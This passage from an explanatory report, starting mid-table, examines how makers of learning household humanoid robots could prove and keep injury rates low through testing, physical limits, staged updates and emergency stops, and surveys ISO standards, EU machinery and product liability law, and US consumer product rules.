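| Injury | Several times below the human rate for the job | People ask for injury rates 2.4 to 4 times lower | The same multiple applies to robots |
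| Death | No likely failure can kill | One death or severe injury can end a programme | Officials will react in the same way |

The inference from cars to robots is weakest for injuries. The safety multiples come from people who were imagining self-driving cars, and nobody knows whether they would want more or less safety from a robot that stands next to a cot.

### Proving that injuries are rare

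By the rule of three, about 60,000 robot-days without an injury would show that the hypothetical robot injures someone less than once in 20,000 days. A hundred test homes would take 600 days to reach that total, and 1,000 homes would take 60. The whole fleet would take about 14 hours, but if the true rate were exactly one injury in 20,000 days, an average of three people would be hurt in that time.

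A robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it injured someone once in 40,000 days, it would have a 22% chance of getting through the test with no injuries. At once in 200,000 days, its chance would be 74%.

The calculation assumes that the test homes resemble the homes of later customers. If the volunteers are mostly adults without small children, the 60,000 days provide little evidence about safety around toddlers. Sixty days in 1,000 homes are more informative than 600 days in 100 homes, because they cover more kinds of furniture, pets and people.

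A software update weakens all of this evidence, since the clean record belongs to the version that earned it. Suppose the maker runs 1,000 test homes and updates the robot every month. Each version then gets only 30,000 robot-days, enough to show an injury rate below one in 10,000 days but not below one in 20,000. Starting again from zero is often too strict, because most updates leave most behaviour alone. The maker could count part of the old record:

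n = n_new + w × n_old

The weight w ranges from 0, for a version that might behave in entirely new ways, to 1, for one that is certain to be at least as safe as before. If the old version ran for 60,000 days, the new one has run for 30,000 and w is 0.5, half of the old days count and the total is back to 60,000. But w is a judgement, and the maker has an interest in setting it high. A high value can be very wrong because more training can make a robot worse, as happened with the AgiBot robots that packed phone boxes.

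Some evidence remains almost fully valid after an update. For example, if a separate controller limits the strength and speed of a robot's arms, and the update can't change that controller, earlier tests of how hard the arms can hit still apply.

### Keeping serious errors rare while the robot learns

The most dependable safeguards work even when the learned software is wrong. A robot with light arms, weak motors and joints that yield on contact can't hit anyone very hard, whatever its neural network commands. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety of this kind, including yielding mechanisms, collision avoidance and control systems that cope with falls and broken parts. Speed matters even more than weight, because the energy of a moving part grows with the square of its speed:

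E = ½mv²

A 3-kilogram forearm moving at 1 metre per second carries 1.5 joules of energy. At half the speed it carries less than 0.4.

Limits on the arms make the robot slower and unable to carry heavy shopping or help someone out of a chair. It is also hard to say how much force is safe. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, lists maximum contact forces for different parts of the body, but it concerns adult workers, and a toddler could be hurt by much less. Nor do limits on the arms make falls less dangerous. If a 60-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, more than 300 times the energy of the forearm.

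A maker can also restrict what the robot does. If lifting people, carrying hot liquids and handling knives made up 5% of the invented robot's tasks but caused 90% of its injuries, forbidding them would cut the fleet's injuries from five a day to one every two days. Cars provide good evidence for this approach. Waymo keeps its cars away from floods and freeways that they can't yet handle. Tesla designed Autopilot for highways, but it also worked on Card Sound Road. But the robot has to recognise forbidden tasks, and an order to clear the table may involve a carving knife. Owners will also be tempted to get around a restriction that makes the robot less useful.

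Simulation lets a robot practise around hot pans and unsteady toddlers thousands of times, much more cheaply than with real machines. But a robot that never fails in simulation may still fail in a real kitchen.

Before each update, engineers can test the new version in a fixed set of dangerous situations, using dummies in place of people. They should block the update if the new version does worse in any situation, even if its average improves. To show that a dangerous failure happens in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 attempts without one, which takes 50 hours at one attempt a minute. They would have to repeat this for every situation, and they would still miss any danger that nobody had thought of.

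Staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. Suppose an update makes the invented robot ten times as likely to injure people. If all 100,000 robots get it at once, they will injure about 350 people in the first week. If only 1,000 get it, they will injure three or four. The maker could decide in advance to withdraw any update if those 1,000 robots injure two or more people within a week. It would then withdraw the bad update 86% of the time, and an update that left the injury rate unchanged only 5% of the time.

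If an update doubled the injury rate, the same rule would catch it only about 16% of the time. Breakages are much more common, so they give an earlier warning. The 1,000 robots would normally break about 35 things a week, and a rise to 70 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. This only helps if breakages and injuries have the same causes, which the maker would have to check. Staged release also delays good updates, including those that fix a known danger. The first households to get an update bear most of its risk, so they should be volunteers who know this.

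A rule for stopping the fleet works best if the maker writes it before anyone has been hurt, when the maker has less money at stake in ignoring it. Stopping the fleet can also hurt people who have come to depend on the robot. Stopping a single robot is a separate problem. An IEEE study group on humanoids recommended that people be able to interrupt everything a robot does, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. Cutting the power is enough to stop a robot vacuum, but a humanoid collapses when its power is cut, as AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) points out. An emergency stop could therefore drop it on the person who pressed the button. The humanoid needs to crouch or sit down first, which takes time and depends on software that may have caused the problem.

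Incident reporting lets makers learn from each other's failures and lets outsiders check the makers' claims. A robot incident report should give the severity of the harm, the software version and how many days the fleet had worked or tasks it had done, to avoid the gaps in the federal reports on Tesla's crashes. But reporting can expose private recordings from inside homes, and a company that reports every minor injury will look worse than one that reports only serious injuries.

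### What the safety standards require

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main international standard for robots that help people in daily life. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers robots that move along the ground at up to 20 kilometres an hour, but not toys, industrial robots or medical devices. According to BSI, the British standards body, makers have to assess each model's risks, including falls, collisions and wrong decisions by the robot, and give users clear instructions and warnings.

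A new edition has been slow to arrive. National standards bodies began voting on a draft in August 2024, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482*. By June 2026, ISO had a final draft awaiting approval. It extends the standard to service robots in shops and other businesses and covers physical contact between people and robots. The new edition was still unpublished in September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

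Neither edition sets a maximum number of injuries. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a South Korean technology policy researcher, criticizes the new text for setting no limits, proposing no test methods and having no means of enforcement. The last complaint is a little unfair, because enforcement is the job of governments, and standards bodies have no such power. The lack of test methods is more serious, because two makers could follow the standard but test their robots in completely different ways, and nobody could compare the results.

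According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't deal with machines that have to keep their balance, such as humanoids. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026, an earlier stage than the new ISO 13482 had reached. It covers only industrial sites (ISO), so even if it were finished it would not apply to a humanoid in a kitchen. Almost no one at home has been trained to use a robot, and Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, says existing standards overlook untrained people.

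A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Public comment closed on 23 September 2026.

### What European law will require

The EU's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of changes to EU rules on artificial intelligence, amended it in July 2026 but did not delay it, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirm. The date for some of the AI requirements has moved, and the Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to write the rules for high-risk AI into the machinery law. These rules will include monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, according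 to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

Robots that learn are a central concern of the European Union's machinery law, as Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. A machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it. Makers must first design out hazards, then add protection against those that remain, and use warnings only for the risk that is left. That order would have counted against Tesla's early reliance on telling drivers to pay attention. Records of new versions of safety software must be available to the authorities for five years.

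The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires an independent body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and changes its own behaviour. This gives makers a strong reason to keep the parts that prevent injuries separate from the parts that learn.

The law is less strict about updates than it first appears, because a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A planned update therefore does not qualify, even if it makes the robot more dangerous. The manufacturer must consider in advance how the robot's behaviour is likely to evolve, but regressions are usually unforeseen.

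It is also unclear whether the law covers home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Under the older machinery directive, a maker could place an appliance suited to both homes and businesses under the low-voltage rules by stating that it was for domestic use, according to *9th Ordinance to the Product Safety Act* by BAuA, the German workplace safety institute. This exclusion fits a vacuum easily but a humanoid that lifts furniture less well. *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, assumes that the machinery rules will apply to autonomous consumer robots. If they don't, the general product safety regulation, which has applied since December 2024, still requires consumer robots to be safe and their makers to keep monitoring them.

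### Who pays when a robot causes harm

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Fewer than four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished turning the directive into national law, while twelve other countries had drafts.

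The directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries, deaths and damage to private property that defects cause. Victims don't have to prove negligence. Courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This removes the most obvious defence for the maker of a robot that learned to do something dangerous in its owner's home.

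Victims can also prove their claims more easily. A court presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence. It can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

Under another provision, a product is not defective merely because a better version came out later, so makers can release an improvement without admitting that the old version was defective. A further provision requires courts to consider any failure to prevent harm when preventing it is the product's whole purpose. A robot sold to stop an elderly person from falling will therefore face a stricter test than one sold to fold towels.

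The directive would also have divided liability for the Card Sound Road crash differently. In Florida, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. Under the European Union's rules, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim, although the maker may be able to recover money from the third party. However, the directive provides for compensation but not for punitive damages like those in the Florida case.

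Companies don't need federal approval to sell a household robot in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees such products under a 1972 law and, like NHTSA with cars, mostly acts after they are on sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, must report it within 24 hours. The commission can order a recall after a hearing, but it usually negotiates one. It generally has to rely on voluntary industry standards if they reduce the risk enough and most companies follow them, so the gaps in ISO's standards also matter in the United States.

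Injured people sue under state law, usually claiming a defective design or inadequate warnings, as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* did. Many states allow punitive damages. In the American system, makers therefore have more freedom before a sale but face larger and less predictable penalties after an injury.

### Would strict limits keep robots from learning?

Robots learn from failures, so tight limits could deprive them of the experience they need. If a maker bans its robots from the stove, they will still be beginners with hot pans when it lifts the ban. Limiting the speed of their arms would also reduce the data they produce, because they would finish fewer tasks. The people who most need a robot, such as those who can't get out of bed alone, would wait longest for one that can help them. Manufacturers have made a related complaint about cost and time, asking the EU in a *Joint industry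 position* to postpone the independent assessment of self-learning safety systems by at least two years.

The objection is a weak argument against limiting the robots' force and speed. In the hypothetical fleet, only five of the 50,000 daily failures injure anyone. If softer, slower arms turned those injuries into harmless bumps, the robots would still make the mistakes and the maker could still learn from them. Halving the speed might halve how much each robot practices, but doubling the size of the fleet would make up for it.

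Banned tasks are harder, because practising a permitted task such as folding towels doesn't teach a robot to lift people. Before it lifts a customer, it can practise in simulation, then on weighted dummies, then on healthy adult volunteers with a trained employee ready to step in. Waymo developed its cars in a similar way, though its trouble on freeways shows that a company can still run into unexpected problems each time it expands. Homes also vary more than streets do, so practising privately will probably teach a robot less than it taught Waymo's cars.

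The argument for releasing cars early depended on their replacing drivers who hurt people. People doing laundry hurt almost no one, so faster learning by a laundry robot brings mainly convenience, which is a poor reason to risk injuring a child. The argument is much stronger for robots that lift patients, because human carers drop people and injure their own backs. If a good lifting robot would prevent 1,000 injuries a year, each year of unnecessary delay would mean about 1,000 more injuries. It may therefore be right to accept more risk from the lifting robot than from the laundry robot, even though the lifting robot can do far more harm.
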